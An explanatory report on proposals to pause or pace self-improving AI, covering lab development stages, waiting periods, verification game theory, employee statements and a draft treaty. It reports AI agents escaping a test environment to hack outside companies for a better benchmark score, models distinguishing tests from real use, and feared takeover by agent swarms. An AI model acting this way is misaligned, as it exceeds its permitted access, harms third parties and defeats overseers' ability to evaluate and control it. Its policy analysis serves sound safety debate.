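# Calls for a Global Pause on Self-Improving AI, and Limits on Who May Use the Strongest Models

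## What self-improving AI is, and where a limit on it could act

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system designs and builds a more capable successor, which then does the same. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build an even better one. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes his conclusion that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion", after which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

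Self-improving AI was only a thought experiment for decades. In 2026 AI companies began to publish figures on how much their systems speed up work on the next ones, and some people inside those companies asked for a way to slow down. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described its progress towards self-improvement in September. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company's chief scientist hoped for a slowdown. How a slowdown would work in practice depends on which stage of a model's development or use it applies to.

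### How labs make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is an organisation that builds such models. A model is a huge network of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly each part influences the next. Nobody writes the weights by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, divides the work of building a model into stages.

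Pretraining is the expensive stage. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The processing power is called compute, and a lab needs it both to train a model and to run it.

Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular job. In post-training, developers refine it with chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. This stage includes much of the work on alignment, the effort to make an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. Developers alternate this training with tests until they are satisfied with the results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common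 for models to distinguish tests from real use, so the tests could miss a dangerous ability.

A lab can then deploy the model internally, for its own staff, or externally, for customers. If it keeps the weights private, outsiders send their requests to the lab's computers, and the lab can filter those requests or cut a user off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its maker cannot recall it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. The public knows least about the models that labs use only internally.

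### Degrees of self-improvement

In self-improvement, AI helps with AI research, and the better AI that results helps more. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls this sense of "self" "purely structural". The word misleads people, because no program has to rewrite its own code. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the loop can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. The loop is recursive because the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

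So self-improvement comes in degrees, and it helps to separate them by what the people still do.

At the lowest degree of self-improvement, AI writes code for researchers, which is ordinary practice in late 2026. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the lab's own Claude models write most of its code.

At the next degree, which also already exists, AI runs experiments that people have chosen. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. 龙玥 (Long Yue) reported this definition in *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, along with OpenAI's next goal, a full "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Some work is already close to exceeding this degree. In April 2026 Anthropic described a project in which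 Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People picked the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

At the highest degree, called full recursive self-improvement, AI designs and trains its successor with no people involved. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described it in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* as a system you could tell to "make a better version of yourself" and that would then do so on its own. It does not exist as of late 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that AI could not yet do this but might be able to in the near future.

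AI agents still lack mostly judgement about what to try. Agents at OpenAI do more of every kind of research task than they did in January, but in figures reported by Long Yue, decisions about what to work on or whether to continue made up only a small part of their output. A system that improves itself also needs a signal of what counts as better, and such signals are good where a computer can verify the answer, as in code and mathematics, but poor elsewhere. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them study systems in which an automatic signal drives the improvement while people audit the results. Very few study a closed loop with no human review. This evidence is incomplete where it matters most, because outsiders see only the part of frontier labs' practice that the labs publish, a limitation the survey acknowledges.

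The self-improvement loop can speed up well before agents manage all of AI development. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a sceptical article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, rightly stresses the distance between agents that do that and agents that answer engineers' requests. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the lab as a single research system, whose pace depends on how much a better AI raises research productivity, how much of that gain survives the rest of the development process, how long it takes to come back as faster research, and how much harder each further advance is than the last. A lab that keeps many people involved can still capture most of the gain if they check and absorb the AI's contributions efficiently. Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly in autumn 2026 as a year before, according to an outside assessment covered in Scripps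 News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), even though it has not reached full self-improvement.

### The four steps

Imagine a lab that is about to build a model called Heron.

The lab starts training the model in January. A limit at this step would forbid the training run, postpone it or restrict the compute it may use. Anthropic imposed a similar delay on itself in 2026, when it moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January.

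Heron is ready in April, and the lab's researchers get it the same afternoon, before any customer has heard of it. Heron writes the software for training the next model, runs hundreds of small experiments overnight and finds out why some of them crashed. This is internal use, the second step, and it is where self-improvement happens. A limit here would bar the staff from using Heron for such work, at least for a while, but they could still test it.

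In July the lab decides whether to release Heron. The lab could decide not to, or a government could block the release. If the lab publishes the weights, there is no fourth step, because the lab no longer controls who uses Heron or for what.

If the developer releases Heron but keeps the weights, it has to decide what outsiders may do with the model. It might give the public a version that refuses to help break into computer networks, and give vetted security firms a version that will help. Rules that give different users different levels of a model's capability are called access tiers.

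A pause on frontier development acts on the first two steps, training and internal use, while access tiers act on the last two, release and outside use. If the lab decides that Heron is too dangerous for the public and withholds it in July, criminals cannot misuse it, which is a substantial benefit. But the lab has been using Heron to develop its successor since April and continues to. Heron speeds up this research as much as it would if it were released. Labs do use models internally before release. Anthropic's charts of coding output, for example, mark a period of "internal access" to Claude Mythos Preview before the model's release.

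Conversely, a pause on all training and research would not restrict the use of existing models. They would all stay on sale, and someone using one for fraud could continue to do so.

The two pairs of steps affect each other. Rivals can train their own models on a released model's answers, a technique called distillation, so a lab that holds a model back may slow its competitors a little. Outside access can also undo a limit on internal use. If a rule stops the lab from using Heron for research but lets it sell Heron to everyone else, a second lab could buy access and use Heron for its own research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) therefore separates limits that bind only a lab's internal use from "uniform" ones that also cover outside use.

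### Pause, pacing, ban and waiting period

People in this debate often talk past each other because they use the same few words for different things.

A pause is a temporary stop to specified AI development, with stated conditions for starting and ending it. In Anthropic's view, a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. A ban has no planned end. Some proposals fall in between, such as a prohibition that lasts until scientists can show a system is safe. Whether that is a ban or a very demanding pause depends on how likely one thinks it is that scientists will ever show this.

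Pacing means deliberately controlling the speed of development, and a full pause is its extreme case. The term is newer and looser than "pause". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, take it to mean moderating when AI above a given level of capability arrives in a given jurisdiction. They were responding to an open letter in which over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible. The policy writer Anton Leicht takes it to mean going faster when security and institutions can cope and slower when they cannot. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he also complains that nobody has settled what pacing would involve in practice, which lets opponents attribute aims to its supporters that they don't hold.

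Descriptions of Anthropic's postponed training run show this confusion. Amodei called it a delay, while the forum post that spread the news, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), called it a pause. The postponement stopped one activity at one company for a fixed time, and the company's research continued.

A waiting period is narrower than any of these. It bars a lab from using a new model to make later models more capable until a set time after the model is trained. Amodei has proposed starting with 60 to 90 days for models significantly more capable than their predecessors. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter version, in which the lab would file a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor and then use the model only for safety testing until the period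 ended. The lab could keep training the model during that time, because blocking training too, annawang argues, would give labs a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

In a simple case, making a lab wait before it uses a new model for research delays the next model by less than the length of the wait. Suppose the lab needs six months to build Heron's successor with its old tools and four months with Heron's help. If it must wait three months before using Heron, it does half the work with its old tools in that time and the other half with Heron in two months. The successor arrives after five months instead of four, a delay of one month. In general, if the new model makes research k times as fast, a wait of length w delays the next model by w × (1 − 1/k), as long as the wait ends before the lab would have finished the job with its old tools. The more a model speeds up research, the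 closer the delay comes to the full wait. This formula covers only one generation, and a standing rule would impose the wait again on each model that followed.

This also shows why the first two steps need separate treatment. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compares Anthropic's six-week training delay with a 14-day waiting period that the company has agreed to try. Lifland estimates that the training delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of two or three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. The waiting period would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. These estimates come from one group's model and are highly uncertain. It still makes sense that the shorter wait would have the larger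 effect, because researchers who already have a strong model can do a lot in the six weeks before a training run starts.

### The main positions

Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a joint pause, and expects it would take part if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Lifland and colleagues want to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", which is in tension with his company's position. He asks instead for laws that pace development and prevent full self-improvement. *RSI Is the New AGI* also rejects a pause, and would regulate dangerous applications while improving the technology as fast as possible. Labs have begun to act on their own by restricting who may use their strongest models and delaying some of their own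 training.

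## The case for preparing a pause that labs would join together

In the policy part of *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, Anthropic called for preparations that would let several labs pause together if they ever had to. A frontier lab could stop its own research without anyone else's agreement, but Anthropic concluded that a pause by one lab "accomplishes much less" than a joint one. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic was the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

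### What a slowdown would buy

AI agents now do much of the work of building AI, but people still have to check that work, and they are not getting faster at checking. At Anthropic, Claude already writes so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. A lab in that position can slow down, have AI do the checking too, or accept unchecked work. Laws and public institutions adapt even more slowly than reviewers do.

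The danger would be greatest with full recursive self-improvement. Today's models occasionally act against their makers' intentions. Anthropic thinks these rare failures could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. It also thinks capable, well-aligned models might solve alignment problems that people have not, or be wise enough to stop. This is among the questions Anthropic is least certain about.

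That uncertainty is a good reason to prepare early. Preparations that are never used will have taken some money and diplomatic effort, but if things go badly and nobody has prepared for a pause, it will be too late to start. Anthropic compares the problem to arms control, where the checks behind agreements such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and the trust they needed, took decades to develop. It doesn't expect to have that much time with AI. So someone who thinks the world needs no pause today can still support the preparations.

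A pause is useful only if researchers can make use of the extra time. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this was the flaw in the 2023 pause proposals. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them for alignment risks was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are capable enough that researchers can learn from how they go wrong. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, if researchers spent it on alignment, could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong. This is a judgement, and nobody has measured how much a given period of alignment research improves safety.

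A slowdown could also do harm. If a careful lab is three months ahead of a careless one and stops for six months, the careless lab overtakes it halfway through and then has the most capable model in the world. Anthropic itself raises this objection, saying that a lone pause would change who is in front but would not start the wider deliberation that is missing. The lab that stopped might also lose influence. In Part 2 of his essay, published on 30 November, Amodei writes that good practices spread when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of some safety practice, which makes those companies much more interested in it. He thinks this works best for the company in the lead.

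### Why each lab races

Suppose two labs, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. The table shows how good each outcome would be for each lab, counting its profits, its influence and the chance of a disaster that would hurt both. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 1, B gets 10 |
| A races | A gets 10, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

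Suppose A cannot see what B is doing. If B is slowing down, A gets 10 by racing and 8 by slowing down too. If B is racing, A gets 4 by racing and 1 by slowing down. So A races whatever it believes about B. B reasons the same way, and they both end up with 4 when they could both have had 8. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applies the term to the labs' situation. This outcome doesn't require either lab to be reckless. Both would rather slow down together than race, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

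Now suppose each lab can check on the other. A promises to slow down as long as it can confirm that B is doing so, and to race otherwise. If the checks work immediately, B can no longer get 10, because A will notice B racing and race too. B gets 8 if both slow down and 4 if both race, so it slows down.

The promise also can't leave A worse off. The worst A can get is 4, which it would have got by racing anyway, whereas a lab that slows down unconditionally risks getting 1. A company can therefore consistently refuse to pause alone and offer to pause with others. Anthropic makes roughly this offer when it writes that it expects to join a verified pause, though "expect" is weaker than "commit" and a rival might reasonably want something firmer.

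The checks don't have to be perfect. Suppose B joins the pause but secretly keeps working, and A has a probability p of catching it early enough to race on equal terms. Cheating then gets B an average of 4p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 6p, while honesty gets it a certain 8. Honesty is better for B if p is more than a third. In general, p has to be more than (W − S)/(W − R), where W is a lab's score for winning alone, S its score for slowing down together and R its score for an open race. The checks therefore have to be better when a lab expects to gain more from winning. If winning alone is worth 40 instead of 10, p has to be more than about 89%. Anthropic calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead.

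Catching a cheat late may not help. If B's head start is still worth 8 or more to it after A finds out, B has no reason to stop, even if it is certain to be caught.

The checks also have to convince an honest lab that its rival is unlikely to cheat undetected. Suppose lab A thinks B will cheat without getting caught with probability q. Joining the pause gets A an average of 8 − 7q, against 4 for an open race, so A should join if q is below four sevenths. But if A considers falling behind a catastrophe and scores it at −20 instead of 1, it should join only if q is below one seventh. A government that sees losing to a rival power as a catastrophe will therefore demand much stronger proof of compliance than a company that fears losing some customers.

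Some labs would need less persuading. A lab that is frightened enough of self-improving AI might score winning alone at only 6, because it would not trust itself with the result. Such a lab would have no reason to cheat on a joint slowdown. It would still race if it expected the other lab to race, because racing would then score 4 and slowing down only 1. It would slow down if it had good evidence that the other lab had slowed.

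The argument fails when one side prefers racing to mutual restraint. It still holds if a lab prefers winning alone, as both labs in the table do, because the checks remove that possibility. But suppose B is confident that it would win an open race, or thinks the dangers are exaggerated, and so scores an open race at 9. B will then race even if A can see everything it does, and A will race in response. Better verification cannot fix this. Someone would have to change B's preference with evidence about the risks, or make racing less attractive with penalties.

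Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reported that on the day the employees' statement appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that preaching AI doom and centralising regulation is the more dangerous course. Someone who believes that may well think a joint slowdown is worse than a race.

### What a credible pause needs

Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause include that several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier take part, in more than one country. The table helps to explain why. If a third lab stayed out and kept working, A and B might get only 3 each from slowing down together, because both would lose the lead to it. They would then do better by racing.

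The labs also have to stop on the same terms, and each has to be able to verify that the others have stopped. Anthropic considers detecting violations a lower standard than verification, and thinks even detection is much harder for AI than for other technologies. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and the chips and electricity it uses have many other purposes.

Stopping has to include internal use, or the labs would come out of the pause with plans for much better training runs.

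Finally, the labs have to agree on what triggers the pause, when it ends and who settles disputes. A lab that judged its own models would have a strong commercial reason to decide that they were not dangerous. *Coordinated pausing*, an earlier paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposed a shared trigger. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and all pause if one model failed. Agreeing on when the pause ends matters as much, because a lab that might accept a six-week pause could refuse one that might last six years. The labs also need someone to settle disputes, because one lab will eventually insist that its new model passes the tests while its rivals insist that it fails.

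Anthropic does not say what would trigger a pause, what test would end it or who would adjudicate. It promises research and discussions with policymakers, other companies and civil society. This is consistent with asking for preparation, but it also means other labs cannot yet accept its offer, because there is no agreement to join.

### What the employees asked for

In July the request spread well beyond Anthropic. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of several frontier companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

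In a statement of a few sentences, the signatories write that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of capabilities accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They think the world may need the option to buy time. But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and no tools exist for slowing down together. So they ask the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

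Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to pause later, with a third party's support. The statement sets no trigger or deadline and does not describe the tools. This probably made it easier to sign, but it makes the signatures weaker evidence of support for any particular policy.

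The leading signatories were unusually senior. They included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day. Its own page later listed 1,171, and the count had passed 1,200 by the time Nolan's article appeared on 29 July.

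A copy of the first day's list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), includes 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a handful from elsewhere. In all, 267 were anonymous. Nearly half of the signatories came from Anthropic, which had already called for a way to pause, and less than a quarter came from Google and Meta combined, though both companies are far larger.

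Two of the companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, officially endorsed the statement, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI wrote in a post, which Huxiu carried in Chinese, that it expected AI might at some point speed up AI development so much that the world would have to control the pace. It offered to work on the tools with other labs and the open-source community, under the US government's lead. Google's company account had posted nothing when Huxiu's article appeared. But two weeks earlier, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed a US-led international body that could brake the whole industry if necessary.

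The signatories' personal comments differed widely, The Decoder noted. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, was more measured. He signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that labs may need ways to coordinate, and he wanted labs to start designing those methods voluntarily before the government got involved.

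Schulman's reason fits the table. A lab that believes its rivals would always rather race has no reason to work on a joint slowdown. That belief is harder to hold if hundreds of people inside each company say publicly that they would like the option of slowing down together, though most of them don't decide what their company does.

The day after the statement came out, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials "the need to pace it as the models get more capable", which he thought was in everyone's interest. Axios, which calls Altman a leading proponent of acceleration, also reported him saying that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording. His reason, he said on a podcast, was that society might need time to harden itself against some of the new capabilities.

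By September the support was broader still. On 12 September the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI, had both responded favourably to Amodei's first essay, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

Such endorsements are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of what a lab would do. In the table, A gains whenever B slows down, whether A slows down or races. So A has reason to endorse a general slowdown even if it intends to cheat. Allowing outside inspections is better evidence, because a lab that plans to cheat has more to lose from them than one that doesn't.

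### What Amodei asks of lawmakers

Amodei's three-step plan from September starts with such checks. In the first step, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei calls this the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable, and he committed Anthropic to it immediately. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, though he notes that some of this coordination is legally difficult without government support. The third step is to seek whatever agreement is possible with authoritarian governments.

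Amodei gave two reasons for proposing this in September. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had acted as a devoted collective, attacking targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He still proposed pacing, a milder remedy than a pause, to give companies enough time to align and safeguard their models and outsiders enough time to confirm that they have. Pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

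Part 2 turns the plan into principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would carry out mandatory tests. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. Lifland finds the proposals as a whole too weak but supports all three requirements.

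In the November version, the government could also block a commercial release, a training run or a lab's internal use of a model if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that Amodei had already asked for a similar power in June. A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. The power is relevant to pacing because it extends to training and internal use. Lifland agrees that the government should have it, but expects contested judgement calls because the science of assessing these risks is still poor.

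The most specific proposal is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei calls a speed limit. It would cover every use of a new model to improve later ones, so lawmakers would not have to settle the hard question of what degree of self-improvement is dangerous. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

The initial wait would probably delay AI by less than Amodei hopes. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that even a wait that recurred for each new model would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by only about four months in total, because labs would carry on with their previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The agreement between these estimates is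 weak support for either, since both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling. But if they are anywhere near right, the initial wait would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants to spend on alignment. For that, the agency would have to lengthen the wait, or the government would have to use its blocking power.

These laws would only be a minimum. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the rules should not protect a company from liability for harm it causes.

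Within one country, laws like these would solve the two labs' problem more directly than a promise does. Suppose a penalty takes 5 points from any lab that races. Racing is then worth 5 instead of 10 if the other lab slows down, and −1 instead of 4 if both race. Each lab now does better by slowing down, whatever the other does, so it needs to trust the regulator but not its rival. The laws would also supply much of what Anthropic found missing in June, because the evaluators would do the checking and a government agency would judge disputes.

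They would not bind a lab in another country. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls in place, and he insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He thinks the United States and its allies are far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. That lead may justify a slowdown of some months without China's agreement. A slowdown longer than the American lead would need China to take part, and the two governments would then face the same problem as the two labs.

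Anthropic's conduct shows how much incentives matter even to a lab that wants to slow down. It has adopted a 14-day wait, while its chief executive recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to the pressure to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals.

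## The case for limiting or stopping self-improvement now

Campaigners asked AI labs to stop more than three years before any frontier lab proposed a way to stop together. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed it, but "it was not heeded", according to the institute's *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026). In September 2025 more than 300 prominent figures signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on enforceable prohibitions for the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. The organisers left the choice of prohibitions to scientists and diplomats. *UN rights chief calls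 for international red lines on AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that a year later, less than four months before the deadline, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still asking the countries that host AI development to agree on such limits. In October 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". No government adopted such a prohibition, but in November 2025 *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a draft treaty.

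### Calls aimed at self-improvement

The 2023 letter was about large training runs, and the superintelligence statement was about what those runs might eventually produce. In 2026 campaigners began to ask for limits on self-improvement, the process that could lead from such runs to superintelligence.

In July more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, nuclear experts and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, met at the Vatican to discuss AI and nuclear war. Their Rome Declaration recommends preventing "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" if people lack the means to monitor it and halt it if necessary (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). Under this recommendation, a lab with those means could proceed, and self-improvement that is not fully automated could continue.

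The calls in September were more urgent. Early that month Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, resigned over self-improvement in a series of posts that millions of people viewed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). On 14 September Türk complained in an open letter to governments and AI developers that everyone now depends on "a small number of powerful companies" to get AI right (The New Indian Express, *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*, 2026).

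Most of Türk's proposals would regulate AI development without stopping any of it. According to *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (Global Issues, 2026), countries that host frontier companies should make them report serious incidents, verify what their models can do and require checks on human rights. But *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) reports that Türk also urged countries to press companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement. The limits would start immediately and last, with no fixed end date, until researchers had done the work needed to make self-improvement safe.

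Brakel, who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, made the same demand on its behalf on 28 September, in response to a joint statement by heads of state. He also wanted governments to invest more in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China, and to avoid shielding AI companies from liability. On 24 September, CeSIA and The Future Society, whose staff had led the red-lines call, issued a statement on self-improvement with AI Safety Connect.

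The weak point of Brakel's demand is that it does not say what the limit would cover. If it covers all AI help with AI research, labs would have to give up tools that their engineers use every day, and someone would have to decide whether minor help, such as correcting spelling, counts. If it covers only full self-improvement, it forbids nothing that a lab can do as of late 2026. A useful rule has to fall somewhere in between, as Amodei's waiting period does. Brakel's condition for ending the limit also needs a judge, because companies and campaigners will disagree about whether the research is finished.

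In *Stop!*, Geoff Ralston (2026), an investor who used to run the start-up programme Y Combinator, directly asked everyone building frontier AI to stop working on self-improvement and general superintelligence until there is clear evidence that such systems are safe. He was asking them to stop alone if necessary, which Anthropic considers much less useful than stopping together.

Anthropic and Ralston disagree because they differ on how bad it would be to lose the race. Anthropic worries about a careless lab taking the lead. Ralston thinks winning is worth little if the race ends in catastrophe. People who expect superintelligence to be a catastrophe whoever builds it have nothing to gain by building it first, so they would lose little by stopping alone and might gain some time, while people who think a careful lab has a much better chance of avoiding catastrophe will want that lab to stay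 ahead. Ralston also wants a verifiable agreement with China, and argues that China has at least as much reason to want a pause.

### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify their proposal, since governments take strict precautions against far smaller risks.

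The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, and either could veto its decisions. Every member would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much further progress would lead to superintelligence, so the practical rules would apply much earlier.

The rules on training depend on how many operations, or single steps of arithmetic, a training run uses in total.

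| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, which may use only techniques on an approved list |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³, on a model that already exists | Prohibited, with the same possible exceptions |

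Scher and colleagues call these numbers guesses. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ in under three hours, so the rules would do little unless inspectors knew where the large clusters were.

The limit is deliberately low. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that used about three times as many. People could keep using all of these models, but new general-purpose models would have to be smaller than many existing ones. This leaves some room for smaller models to become more capable.

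Models trained with a fixed amount of compute become more capable over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability has historically fallen threefold each year. At that rate, it falls a hundredfold in a little over four years, so a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would then take only 10²², and anyone could train it without asking permission. The estimate dates from before AI did much of the research, so the fall may be faster now. A single discovery can also cause a sudden drop. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, which equals about two years of progress at the historical rate.

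So the draft also restricts research. Countries would have to prevent work on better ways of training general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites that inspectors would miss, and on more efficient AI chips. They also could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, could continue. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to make a limit on compute last. They point to the US atomic energy law of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default. They also think the number of researchers to track is manageable, with about 5,000 at the leading AI companies and perhaps only hundreds who are critical to frontier models.

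Under these rules, the lab in the earlier example could not train Heron. It could keep selling its older models, but its staff could not use them to look for better training methods. The draft therefore covers internal use as well as training, but mostly does not restrict how customers use existing AI.

Governments would not have to accept all this at once. Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical path with six stages:

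1. The United States and China make a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start research on verification.
2. They exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems each year and tell each other before large training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits on training, chips and research, and test ways of checking compliance.
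4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments use the time to work on alignment, unemployment, misuse and concentration of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The halt begins only at stage four, so even governments that had decided to stop AI development would let it continue while they negotiated, unless they first agreed on a temporary limit.

The agreement would have no expiry date, and Scher and colleagues expect it might have to last decades. Countries could lift it once researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems, experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse were in place. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or destroy its large chip clusters. The agreement is formally a pause, though a very demanding one, since its last stage is to build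 superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They would rather have a longer agreement that leaders can end early than one that expires before the work on alignment is done.

### The argument against waiting for a warning

Governments could prepare such an agreement now and bring it into force only if AI becomes dangerous, but Scher and colleagues argue that by then it could be too late.

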